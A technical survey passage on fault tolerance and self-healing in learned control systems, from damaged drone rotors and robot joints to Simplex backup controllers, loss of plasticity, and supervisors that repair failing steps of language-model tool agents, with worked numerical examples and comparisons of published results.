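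Some policies already produce estimates that an alarm could use, as Rapid Embodiment Adaptation does for joint ranges. *FT-WBC* (2026) describes a legged robot that estimates a fault probability for each of its 12 leg joints. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) gives the policy a continuous health value for each joint. In simulation, this policy did better on the main measures than one trained under the same kind of degradation without health values. A readable estimate therefore does not always reduce performance, although it did for the floating robot.

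Engineers can also keep the estimator outside the policy and connect it only to the alarm. The policy's actions then stay the same, but this requires extra computation and another component to test. The estimate can still be wrong, particularly when two hidden conditions have the same effect on the data.

### Sending small test signals

If a fault and a harmless change look the same in normal operation, the controller can add a small signal to its commands and measure the response. Engineers call this active fault diagnosis. Noom, Soloviev and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* that a faulty system under feedback control may still produce normal-looking data, and a well-chosen input can expose the fault.

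Detecting a fault with a small test signal takes many tests. If the controller raises the command by 0.2, a healthy actuator raises the output by 0.2, and one with e = 0.8 raises it by 0.16. If the noise in each measured response has a standard deviation of 0.1, the controller needs about 56 tests before the difference of 0.04 is three times the standard error. Doubling the signal reduces this to 14 tests but disturbs the flight twice as much. Once compensation has pushed the command to 12.5, the controller can add at most 0.5 before it reaches the limit.

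Zaccaria, Sartor and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)*, trained a policy to control the liquid levels in three simulated tanks while choosing commands that would help identify actuator faults. The reward was higher when a separate estimator's output was closer to the actuators' true condition, and the levels were allowed to leave their permitted range in at most 15 per cent of steps on average. The policy learned to send one large command followed by several small corrections in the opposite direction. The expected squared error of the fault estimates was about 63 per cent lower than with a conventional controller that added random signals.

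But the tank levels left their permitted range in about 12 per cent of steps, compared with almost none under the conventional controller. The limit also applied only to the average, so violations could cluster in the most difficult situations, which a tank can tolerate more easily than a drone near a wall.

Choosing the best test signal can also require too much computation for use in flight. Noom and colleagues cite an earlier method that took 7.5 hours to plan inputs that would distinguish three simple models, with only three input values to choose from. They replace the exact calculation with an approximation fast enough to update during operation, but tested it only in simulation and on linear models.

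A delivery drone can avoid much of the risk by pulsing each motor on the landing pad before take-off. This test needs no spare altitude and distinguishes a weak motor from a heavy parcel, but it cannot detect a fault that begins in the air.

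## Recovering from damaged sensors and actuators

A controller can handle a fault in flight through passive or active fault tolerance. In the passive approach, a single controller handles many faults without identifying any of them. In the active approach, a detector identifies the fault, and the controller then switches to a different control rule or changes how it uses the remaining parts.

According to *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), research on four-rotor drones has concentrated on active methods because passive tolerance needs spare capacity, and a drone with only four rotors has little. But active methods depend on a fast diagnosis, because a drone that keeps flying under its original controller after a fault may reach a state from which it cannot recover. Many earlier studies avoided this problem by giving the controller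 the fault information directly.

Passive methods can still cope with severe damage. *NMPC-based Unified Posture Manipulation and Thrust Vectoring for Agile and Fault-Tolerant Flight* (2025) describes a controller by Ke and colleagues that treats failed rotors as a disturbance to the commands. The controller can stabilise a quadrotor that has lost one, two or three rotors, without information about the fault.

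### How much thrust a weak motor loses

A rotor's thrust rises with the square of its speed. If a fault reduces the speed to a fraction λ of the commanded value ω, the thrust is

F = k(λω)² = λ² kω²

where k is a constant for the rotor. At 80 per cent of its speed, the rotor produces 0.8² = 0.64, or 64 per cent, of its thrust. At 90 per cent, it produces 81 per cent. To restore the full thrust at λ = 0.8, the controller has to command 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the normal speed.

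One weak rotor also limits the other three, because a quadrotor needs equal thrust from all four to hover level without turning. If one rotor can produce only 64 per cent of its normal maximum thrust, the others cannot exceed that level without tilting or turning the drone. A small drone that could lift 2.25 times its weight with healthy rotors can then lift only 1.44 times its weight, which is enough to hover but leaves less thrust in reserve.

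For a leg joint, researchers usually apply the effectiveness fraction to the motor's torque, so a joint at 80 per cent effectiveness delivers 80 per cent of its torque. A "20 per cent fault" can therefore mean a 20 per cent loss of force in one study and a 36 per cent loss in another.

### A learned correction for a quadrotor

In *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) simulated a 27-gram Crazyflie drone that had to hover at a target after one motor lost 10 to 20 per cent of its speed. A conventional controller calculated the motor commands from the errors in position and tilt, and a learned policy added a correction of at most 20 per cent.

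The policy also received eight numbers summarising the drone's hidden conditions. A transformer estimated them from the last second of flight, after two-stage training like that of Rapid Motor Adaptation. For comparison, the researchers gave the same hybrid controller an older type of estimator, a convolutional network. They ran each version from 100 random starting positions:

| Controller | Success | Typical position error |
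|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 53% | 1.220 m |
| Learned correction, older estimator | 86% | 0.153 m |
| Learned correction, transformer | 95% | 0.129 m |
| Reference without a fault | 100% | 0.063 m |

The results were similar on two drones not used in training. The transformer version succeeded in 91 per cent of trials on a drone 50 per cent heavier and in 96 per cent on one 30 per cent lighter. But success required only that the drone stay within 0.173 metres of the target for one second, so a drone that later drifted away would still count as a success.

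Most of the improvement over the conventional controller probably came from the learned correction rather than the better estimate. The older estimator's typical error was about 50 times the transformer's, yet using it led to only nine fewer successes in 100. The comparison did not include a version with the correction but no estimator, which would have tested this directly.

The 20 per cent cap limits both how much the correction can repair and how much harm it can do. If a motor is running at 80 per cent speed, a 20 per cent increase brings it to 0.8 × 1.2 = 96 per cent of its normal speed and 92 per cent of its normal thrust. The conventional controller has to make up the rest. If the correction can also lower commands by 20 per cent, a wrong one could reduce a healthy motor to 64 per cent of its normal thrust, the same loss as in the worst fault in the study.

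Kim and colleagues did not test complete motor failure or fly a real drone. The conventional controller they used for comparison had no fault handling, so the study does not show whether reinforcement learning improves on an established fault-tolerant design.

In *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025) train a network to correct for faults and keep updating only one of its layers during operation. They calculate the ideal correction for many simulated faults and train the network to imitate it. They then disturb the weights of each layer in turn and select the layer whose changes most reduce the tracking error under unfamiliar faults. Under their assumptions, the tracking error stays within a bound, which is tighter if a detector also estimates each actuator's effectiveness. The proof does not cover complete actuator failure because it assumes that every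 actuator retains some effectiveness.

### Losing a whole rotor

When a rotor stops, the drone can no longer hover level without spinning. The opposite rotor has to run slowly to keep the drone balanced, so the other two carry nearly all the weight. Those two turn in the same direction, which makes the body spin the other way. With all four rotors the drone could lift 2.25 times its weight, but now it can lift only about 1.125 times, so even a small parcel might be too heavy for it to carry.

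Zhou and colleagues flew a real 1.15 kg quadrotor in this condition through cluttered rooms and forests. Their detector compares motor speeds and the drone's motion with a model. The controller is conventional and uses a model of the drone to predict the effect of possible commands and choose the best sequence. Both run 200 times a second. Plates on the landing gear slow the spin enough for the laser scanner to map obstacles.

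There is less evidence from hardware that learned controllers can handle this fault. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves physical experiments and the loss of two rotors to future work. *NMPC-based Unified Posture Manipulation and Thrust Vectoring for Agile and Fault-Tolerant Flight* mentions a physical drone that a partly learned controller kept hovering, but the fault was a constant error in the motor commands.

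Active methods can also make better use of a partially working motor. *Fault-Geometry-Aware Control Allocation for Emergency Quadrotor Landing under Single-Motor Loss of Effectiveness* (2026) compares several ways of dividing the required thrust and turning forces among the motors. The simulations test the same fault in different motors, and the final controller chooses a method based on which motor is weak.

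### Does a policy need to know which joint is weak?

Simulated legged robots provide a more direct comparison of the two strategies. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* tests three policies under the same faults. One trained only on healthy robots, one trained with faults but received no information about them, and one also received an estimate of each joint's health from the last ten steps. The results are average returns, or success rates for the robot arm:

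| Task | Healthy training | Training with faults | Faults and health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged simulated walker, walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Four-legged Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Two-legged Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Robot arm, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Training with faults helped the Go2 but made little difference to the walker and none to the arm. The health estimates helped in every task, which supports identifying the fault when different faults require different movements.

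However, the simulated faults on the Go2 and Cassie were unusual in that they reduced how far the commanded joint angle could move from its normal position but left the motor at full strength. A motor that has lost torque might reach the right angle when unloaded but give way under the robot's weight. The tests on these two robots also always included at least one degraded joint, so they do not show whether using the health estimates makes a healthy robot perform worse.

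### Separate experts for separate failures

Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, train a separate expert network for each failure. A detector uses the robot's recent movement to select one of four experts, which handle a healthy robot, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg and two failed hind legs. With two failed hind legs, the robot must drag its body along with its front legs, which has little in common with normal walking.

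Turrisi and colleagues compared this system with a single policy trained by PPO, using 8,192 simulated Go2 robots. The two earned similar rewards when the robot was healthy. The experts did better when one leg failed, and their advantage was largest when both hind legs were disabled. Experts with 32 units in each layer performed about as well as a single policy with 128, which would help on robots with little computing power.

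The researchers first had an undamaged, real Go2 robot walk over rocks. They then disabled both hind legs, and it pulled itself across flat ground. Finally, they disabled only one hind leg, and it crossed the rocks on its other three legs. They do not report a success rate for these tests or how often the detector selected the wrong expert.

Each additional expert requires more simulated robots for training because it learns only from robots with its own fault. Turrisi and colleagues used about 4,096 simulated robots per fault. Covering a healthy robot, four single-leg failures and six pairs of failed legs would take 11 experts and about 45,000 simulated robots, although left-right symmetry could reduce this. Even then, no expert would be trained specifically for a leg that has lost half its strength, which is a condition between healthy and failed.

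### Changing the gait of a heavy robot

Small robots can often recover with quick steps, but heavier ones have more momentum and less spare motor strength. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) therefore let the policy for Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot, change how often the robot steps. The policy outputs joint positions and a stepping frequency 50 times a second.

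The policy infers the fault from three successive observations, without a separate detector or a set of experts. During training, the critic receives the true condition of every joint and compresses it into an internal code. An extra loss term trains the policy to produce the same code from its own sensor readings. Adding one past observation gave most of the benefit, and longer histories helped little.

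Gravina and colleagues made the faults more severe as the robot improved. A failing joint began training with 25 per cent of its torque and lost another 1.25 percentage points each time the robot followed its commands well enough, until the joint had no power. In the tests, 1,024 simulated robots walked for five seconds before a random joint lost power, then had to keep walking for another 20 seconds. The full method came closer than versions without the history or the extra loss term to matching a policy that received the true fault information. Knee failures were generally the hardest to handle.

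To test the adjustable timing, the researchers disabled a front knee on a simulated robot walking at 0.7 metres per second. Both their policy and one without a timing output switched to a three-legged gait. The policy with adjustable timing stepped faster while one leg supported the robot and slower while two did. Its steps were more regular than the other policy's, and the healthy joints accelerated less sharply.

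The real Kyon robot kept walking on flat ground after losing power in a rear knee, but the researchers do not report how often this recovery succeeds. They tested stairs with 10 cm steps and ramps of up to 13 degrees only in simulation, where the policy received the exact height of the ground. On the real robot, they set the height inputs to zero.

### Searching for a new behaviour after damage

In an earlier approach, the robot searched for a suitable behaviour only after it was damaged. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret first used simulation to build a repertoire of about 13,000 gaits for a six-legged robot, and stored the speed expected from each gait on an undamaged robot. After damage, the robot tried promising gaits and used each result to correct its predictions for similar ones.

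Suppose gait A has a predicted speed of 0.30 metres per second, a similar gait B has 0.29, and a very different gait C has 0.25. The damaged robot tries A and reaches only 0.10, which is 0.20 below the prediction. If the similarity to A is 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C, the new predictions are

B: 0.29 − 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.11

C: 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.23

The robot skips B and tries C next. It stops once its best measured speed is at least 90 per cent of the highest remaining prediction. The physical robot found a working gait in under two minutes, without identifying the damage.

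Policies trained on simulated faults have largely replaced searching a repertoire of stored gaits for legged robots. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) lists several recent examples, including policies that receive fault information and single policies that learn from several others specialised in particular faults. These policies respond while the robot is still walking, whereas a robot searching a repertoire has to make several attempts and may fall during some of them. The search still has an advantage for damage that nobody simulated, provided that one of the stored gaits works.

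Collecting data after damage carries the same risk for wheeled vehicles. Pokhrel, Datar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling*, trained a model to predict the motion of damaged vehicles from their recent movement and a written description of the damage, which an outside monitoring system has to supply. In simulation with a broken axle, the model's squared error was 0.26. A model trained on healthy vehicles had an error of 2.02, which rose to 2.51 after 20 seconds of extra training on the damaged vehicle and was still 1.73 after ten minutes.

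The written diagnosis contributed little to this result. In a separate test, the error rose only from 0.28 to 0.29 when Pokhrel and colleagues described a vehicle with a broken axle as undamaged. Most of the improvement probably came from training on damaged vehicles and from the recent movement. The model only predicts motion, so a separate controller would still have to choose the commands.

### Faulty sensors and lost visual cues

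A damaged sensor gives the policy false information about a machine that may be working normally. Wafi (2026), in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, handles sensor and actuator faults in a simulated quadrotor by estimating their size and subtracting them:

corrected reading = y − f̂_s

corrected command = u − f̂_a

An observer estimates the sensor and actuator faults as f̂_s and f̂_a. The estimation error shrinks to zero if the faults are constant, there are no disturbances, and the measurements contain enough information to separate the faults.

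That condition is hard to meet for sensors. If the height sensor reads 5 metres too high, its readings match those of a drone that really is 5 metres higher. In Wafi's simplified model, height does not affect how the drone moves, so nothing else in the data distinguishes the two cases. The same is true of constant errors in the three measured angles. A real drone would need a second source of information, such as a satellite position or an accelerometer.

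Berntzen, Fatima and Moonen (2026), in *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry*, deal with a working camera that has lost sight of what it needs. Their simulated vehicle follows a painted line, and a recovery module with hand-written rules takes over when the line disappears:

1. The controller waits 0.6 seconds in case the line reappears.
2. The vehicle turns on the spot for up to two seconds and accepts a wider range of colours as the line. It must detect the line in five successive images before it continues.
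3. If that fails, the vehicle drives towards the nearest stored position where it recently saw the line, with a limit of eight seconds, and searches again.
4. After three failed searches, it stops.

The published procedure allows three searches and two drives, so a failed recovery can last 0.6 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 8 = 22.6 seconds, plus processing time. The vehicle found the line again in 103 of 119 tests (87 per cent), with a median time of 3.26 seconds. Turning on the spot was enough in 34 of these recoveries, and the other 69 required a drive to a stored position. The failures occurred when no useful position was nearby, when an obstacle kept hiding the line, or when errors in the estimated position sent the vehicle to the wrong place.

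The success rate depends on T_max, the longest tolerable recovery time. A tenth of the successful recoveries took longer than 7.27 seconds, so if T_max were set to that value, only about 93 of the 119 tests, or 78 per cent, would count as successes. Another tenth took 0.41 seconds or less, which is shorter than the 0.6-second wait, so the line may have reappeared before the recovery module acted.

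### Choosing between the strategies

| Strategy | Delay before a new response | Faults covered | Cost when nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy trained on many faults | No diagnosis needed | Faults similar to those in training | It may move more cautiously than necessary |
| Policy with an estimate of the fault | From a few observations to about a second | Faults similar to those in training, including partial ones | A wrong estimate can disturb a healthy machine |
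| Detector and separate experts | Detection time plus the switch | Faults that have an expert | Little in Turrisi and colleagues' simulation, unless a false alarm selects the wrong expert |
| Search through stored behaviours | Up to about two minutes | Any damage that a stored behaviour can survive | None until the search begins |

The last column has the least evidence. Turrisi and colleagues compared both their controllers on healthy robots, but most of the other studies focus on performance after a fault. Tests on healthy machines matter because an estimator that helps under faults can make an undamaged machine less reliable, as it did in RoboAda's tests. If faults affect one flight in 1,000, a controller that saves half of those flights but causes a failure in one healthy flight in 500 causes more failures than it prevents.

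For the delivery drone, the choice depends largely on the available time. A two-minute search is useless in the air, and even a one-second estimate may come too late after a rotor stops. The drone needs a controller that can keep it stable before any diagnosis, then a detector that identifies the weak motor and reduces the demands on it. A ground vehicle can usually stop first, so it can use a slower search that covers more kinds of damage.

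## Recovering from faults in the decision system itself

A machine with sound motors and sensors can still fail because its controller makes bad decisions. Poor performance with a small residual points to a fault of this kind. The right repair depends on what has gone wrong with the decisions:

| Fault | Example | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is stuck or in danger | A drone in a courtyard keeps turning back towards the same wall | A recovery module takes over for a while |
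| Updates have damaged the policy | After a week of learning from heavy parcels, the drone climbs too fast when empty | The controller restores earlier weights |
| The network has lost its ability to learn | The drone flies as well as before, but further training no longer improves it | The learning algorithm re-initialises some units |
| A software agent repeats a failing step | A booking agent keeps sending the same incomplete address to a map service | A supervising program tries a different repair and limits the attempts |

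### Handing control to a recovery module

Backup controllers are older than learned policies. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the Simplex architecture to test complex new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers while the machines were running. The architecture combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

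The system has to switch to the safe controller early enough for that controller to succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the safe controller can keep the machine within its safety limits from that state onward. A common rule is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the state can move in one time step, and to switch as soon as the machine leaves this smaller set.

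Suppose the delivery drone is flying towards a wall at 6 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2a = 36/8 = 4.5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks 50 times a second, the drone could get 0.12 metres closer and speed up to 6.08 metres per second before the next check, so the safe controller has to take over about 4.74 metres from the wall. With only two checks a second, the drone could reach 8 metres per second between checks, and the takeover distance rises to 11.5 metres.

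The distance also depends on the hidden conditions. If a heavy parcel reduces the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs 6 metres to stop, and a takeover at 4.74 metres is too late. Engineers have to design the switching rule for each machine, and a rule based on an unloaded drone does not guarantee that a loaded one will stop in time.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional version, the safe controller then stays in control permanently. Their design hands control back to the neural controller and also retrains it after it has proposed a potentially unsafe command. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) likewise returns control once the system is safe and stable. The condition for handing back should be stricter than the one for taking over. If the drone switched in both directions at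 4.74 metres, the two controllers could alternate every few steps. Requiring 8 metres of clearance for a full second before handing back would prevent this.

Abrupt takeovers can cause trouble too. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) therefore mixes the two commands:

u = W₁u_high-performance + W₂u_safe

Ordinary Simplex changes the weights from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1 in one step, while the weighted version allows values in between. But mixing the commands is not always safe. If one controller would pass a tree on the left and the other on the right, the average of their commands could steer the drone into the tree.

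### Switching on estimated risk

Calculating the recoverable states requires a good model of the machine and its surroundings, which engineers seldom have for a robot that works from camera images. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, replaced the calculation with a learned estimate. Their agent has a task policy, which pursues the reward, and a recovery policy, which tries only to reduce risk. A separate network, the safety critic, estimates the risk of each action:

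Q_risk(s_t, a_t) = E[ v_t + γ_risk v_{t+1} + γ_risk² v_{t+2} + … ]

Here, v is 1 in a state that violates a safety constraint and 0 otherwise. A run ends at its first violation, so with γ_risk = 1 the sum is the probability of ever having one. At each step, the task policy proposes an action, and the agent follows a simple rule:

- if Q_risk ≤ ε_risk, it carries out the proposed action;
- if Q_risk > ε_risk, it carries out the recovery policy's action instead.

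The agent repeats this check at every step, so the task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action that is safe enough, without a separate condition for returning control.

The discount factor γ_risk determines how early the recovery policy takes over. With γ_risk = 0.8, a collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a risk of 0.8⁵ = 0.33, and one six steps away has a risk of 0.26. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy would therefore take over only five steps before impact. At 50 steps per second that is 0.1 seconds, but the drone in the earlier example needs 1.5 seconds to stop. With γ_risk = 0.99, a certain collision 1.5 seconds (75 steps) away has a risk of 0.47, which is above the threshold, so the recovery policy would take over in time.

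The safety critic has to learn from examples of failure. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these in advance by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. Performance was much worse without this preparation. Stopping updates to the critic and the recovery policy during use did far less harm. In a task of pulling one block out from among others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results.

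The researchers measured the ratio of successes to violations, adding one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. In six simulated tasks, the method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. They also tested the method on a physical surgical research robot, which had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacles. Its ratio was three times that of the best alternative, but they ran each method only three times and compared the method with only two others.

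A good ratio can still include many violations, and the first may destroy a drone. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy took over too late or chose the wrong actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the same trigger could call a human supervisor. That would help with a robot arm that can stop and wait, but a person would have little time to react if a drone were 1.5 seconds from a wall.

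### Repairing driving decisions

A recovery module can also correct single decisions without taking over completely. *ADReFT* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds such a module to two driving systems in the CARLA simulator. Roach is a single neural network, and Pylot has separate modules for prediction, planning and control.

ADReFT receives the positions and headings of nearby vehicles, along with the car's planned path and action. It outputs a risk score between 0 and 1 and a repair, which is one of ten throttle or brake settings from 0.8 (strong throttle) to −1.0 (full braking). The repair replaces the car's own action only if the score is above a threshold and the repair is more cautious. For example, when the score is above the threshold, a repair of −0.6 replaces a planned throttle of 0.4 but not braking at −0.8.

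For each driving system, the researchers collected 200 runs that ended in a collision and 200 that did not, in five situations such as left turns and joining a motorway. They then repeated all the runs with ADReFT and, for comparison, with a fixed rule that reacts to the estimated time to collision:

| Driving system and repair | Collisions prevented | Good runs spoiled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
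| Roach, ADReFT | 90.5% | 5.5% | 85.0 |
| Roach, fixed rule | 58.0% | 3.0% | 55.0 |
| Pylot, ADReFT | 78.5% | 2.5% | 76.0 |
| Pylot, fixed rule | 42.0% | 1.5% | 40.5 |

The average safety improvement of 80.5 per cent that Cheng and colleagues report is the mean of 85.0 and 76.0. On average, ADReFT prevented 84.5 per cent of the collisions in the test and caused a new one in 4 per cent of the good runs. The test had as many collisions as good runs, so the 80.5 per cent figure does not predict the reduction in collisions on the road. At the test's rates of prevented and new collisions, ADReFT reduces the total only if more than about 4.5 per cent of runs would otherwise end in a collision, and ordinary driving is far safer than that. It would probably cause collisions in a smaller share of ordinary runs, though, since even the good runs in the test came from crash-prone situations.

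Reinforcement learning has a limited role here. The researchers first trained the whole network on labelled examples, marking a moment as dangerous if it came less than three seconds before a collision or if an obstacle was within one metre. The labels gave full braking as the correct response to every dangerous moment. Reinforcement learning then adjusted only the repair action, with a reward for staying close to the car's own decision when the risk was low and a penalty of 10 for a violation such as a collision. This raised the difference from 75.5 to 85.0 for Roach and from 72.0 to 76.0 for Pylot, and made the interventions milder. Reinforcement learning without the labelled examples reached only 30.5 and 28.5.

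In all the tests, the cars had perfect information about their surroundings. ADReFT could change only throttle and braking, so it cannot steer around an obstacle. It also cannot correct a mistake that begins when the cameras miss a pedestrian.

*Self Healing of a Mixed Autonomy Traffic System* (Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen, 2025) applies learned recovery to a whole stretch of road. In simulated traffic, a learned policy takes control of the automated cars and traffic lights only after the system detects a crash, a speed problem or a drop in performance. The system averaged 86.74 per cent fewer crashes than a baseline learned recovery policy that lacked an attention mechanism, a part of the network that picks out the most relevant inputs. The figure therefore measures the benefit of attention, not of recovery itself.

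### Restoring a saved policy

A recovery module can keep a machine safe while its policy is faulty, but it may have to intervene repeatedly until the policy is repaired. If updates caused the damage, the controller can return to earlier weights, which is much faster than training new ones. It saves the weights at intervals, along with the performance and conditions at the time, and after a fault it loads the latest set that passes its tests.

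Restoring an earlier policy discards what the controller has learned since that policy was saved. Suppose the drone updates its policy after every flight and saves the weights every 50 flights. The update after flight 340 is bad, but there is not enough evidence to raise an alarm until flight 360. The save from flight 350 already contains the damage, so the controller has to return to the one from flight 300 and loses the effect of 60 flights, 40 of them from before the fault. More frequent saves or faster detection would reduce this loss. The controller could also keep the data from the 40 good flights and train on them again, provided it can tell when the damage began.

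Restoring also assumes that the old policy is better under today's conditions:

J(π_old, c_now) > J(π_now, c_now)

In *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024) make the equivalent point about predictive models. In one experiment, they corrupted the inputs of models that worked with electricity data. A method that reused old models was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for leaving the current model unchanged. Earlier versions had no advantage because the fault was in the data.

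The drone could make the same mistake. If one of its motors has weakened since flight 300, the current weights may contain a correction for it that the old ones lack. The controller should compare the two sets of weights before switching, ideally in a simulator set to the latest estimate of the hidden conditions.

### When the network can no longer learn

Loss of plasticity is harder to notice, because a network that has become worse at learning can still perform well at what it already knows. J may stay above J_min until conditions change and the policy fails to improve. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) demonstrated the problem in image classification and reinforcement learning. Networks trained with standard methods gradually became worse at learning new problems, until they did no better than a shallow network.

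Units that stop responding are one cause. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If an update makes its input negative in every situation, its output and the gradient for its incoming weights are always zero, so ordinary training cannot revive it.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps re-initialising a small number of little-used units. It ranks the units by a running average of their utility:

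utility of unit i = |output of unit i| × Σ |outgoing weights of unit i|

A unit with an average output of 0.01 and outgoing weights that add up to 2 has a utility of 0.02. If its output averaged 0.5, its utility would be 1. The algorithm gives the least useful units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the new units do not immediately disturb the policy. It also protects them from replacement for a while so that they have time to become useful. At a replacement rate of 0.0001 per update, a layer of 200 units gets one new unit every 50 updates.

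Later work supports the remedy but complicates the explanation. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) followed simulated walking robots for 400 million steps, or about three months at 50 steps per second. With ordinary training, the share of dormant units rose steadily, then faster after 200 to 300 million steps, around the time returns fell. The share stayed nearly flat with continual backpropagation and with the paper's own method, which uses partial rather than all-or-nothing resets.

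However, the number of dormant units varies widely between tasks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) found that under PPO the number rose in every setting that used ReLU units, and that resetting the dormant units kept it near zero. Two other simulated environments produced almost no dormant units. In MountainCar, a simple task in which a car must climb a hill, many units were dormant before training began because the observations hardly varied, so a high count does not prove damage.

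*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) cites earlier findings that the count is an unreliable guide to how much plasticity a network has lost, and that the loss can have several independent causes. *SingularClip* (2026) describes one that resets of dormant units do not directly address. In some networks, multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged but makes the gradients smaller. The effective step size is then

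α_effective = α / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights. If training doubles the size of the weights, the effective step size halves, and learning can eventually stall even though every unit is active.

Other remedies therefore act on the whole network. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) keeps signals at roughly the same strength across layers, which reduced or even reversed the build-up of dormant units. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) tests continual backpropagation alongside layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer. Its networks use units that saturate at a maximum or minimum output instead of dropping to zero, so the paper redefines utility to favour units that can still change.

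No single count can show whether a network has lost plasticity, so the most direct check is to train a copy of the policy in simulation on a standard set of new conditions and measure how fast it improves. If the copy takes twice as long to improve as one tested six months ago, the network has lost plasticity, even if the drone's deliveries are still on time.

### Software agents that repeat a failing step

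A software agent built on a language model works in a loop. The model reads the task and the results so far and chooses a tool, such as a database search. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model's weights usually stay fixed, so it may well repeat a failed action unless the new text points to a different one.

*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, distinguishes failures inside one agent from failures between agents. A single agent may reason incorrectly, call a tool with invalid arguments, lose important information from its memory or exceed its permissions. Groups of agents can also fail because of an unclear task, a bad plan or too many messages. Some groups stop before finishing the work, while others pass a task between agents until they reach a time limit.

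Retrying works only for some of these failures. If a tool fails at random one time in five, it fails three times in a row in only 0.8 per cent of cases. If the agent has left out the postcode, every identical attempt fails. Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, therefore use a supervising program that matches each class of failure to a limited set of repairs:

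| Failure | First repairs | When to stop or ask for help |
|---|---|---|
| The tool does not respond | Wait and retry, or use an equivalent tool | Repeated timeouts and no substitute |
| The tool rejects the arguments | Correct the arguments | Repeated rejection |
| The information is out of date | Fetch it again or try another source | The evidence is still inadequate |
| Two sources disagree | Check an independent source | The conflict outlasts the budget |
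| The agent repeats itself without progress | End the loop and replan from the last stable point | The budget is used up |

The budget limits retries, new plans, substitute tools, time and cost. Failed repairs count towards it. After each repair, a verifier checks whether the result is complete and supported by the evidence. If it isn't, the supervisor treats the repair as a new failure.

Babu and Agrawal tested the design on 100 artificial tasks with simulated tools and deliberate faults. It completed 98.8 per cent of them, compared with 94.5 per cent for plain retrying and 93.8 per cent for replanning after every failure. With only one repair attempt, the figures were 94.0, 85.3 and 88.2 per cent. With five attempts, all three methods succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time, so diagnosis matters most when few attempts are allowed. In a separate test, success fell from 99.3 to 95.7 per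 cent when they removed the step that identifies the type of failure.

Verification mattered when tools returned plausible but wrong answers, but made no difference to success when they failed openly. The system passed on such wrong answers undetected in 17.6 per cent of its completed outputs without the verifier, and in none with it. The full design needed about 45 per cent more calls to tools, models and verifiers than retrying did.

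These results probably overstate the advantage in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the repairs for the same kinds of fault they injected. In a small test with a live language model, all three methods completed all 30 of their runs. The tools in that test were still simulated, so a repeated call did no harm. If a real agent orders a parcel and the confirmation times out, retrying may order a second one. Babu and Agrawal recommend stricter checks, and possibly human approval, for actions that cannot be undone.

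### Diagnosing the failure in advance

DARC, from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, moves most of the diagnosis to before deployment. The researchers, who work at Ant International, run an agent on practice tasks, identify the main reason it fails in that family of tasks, and exclude repairs that do not address it. They then try short sequences of the remaining repairs and choose the one with the highest score:

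score = success rate − λ × max(0, average cost − free allowance)

The number λ sets how heavily extra cost counts. The chosen sequence stays fixed during use.

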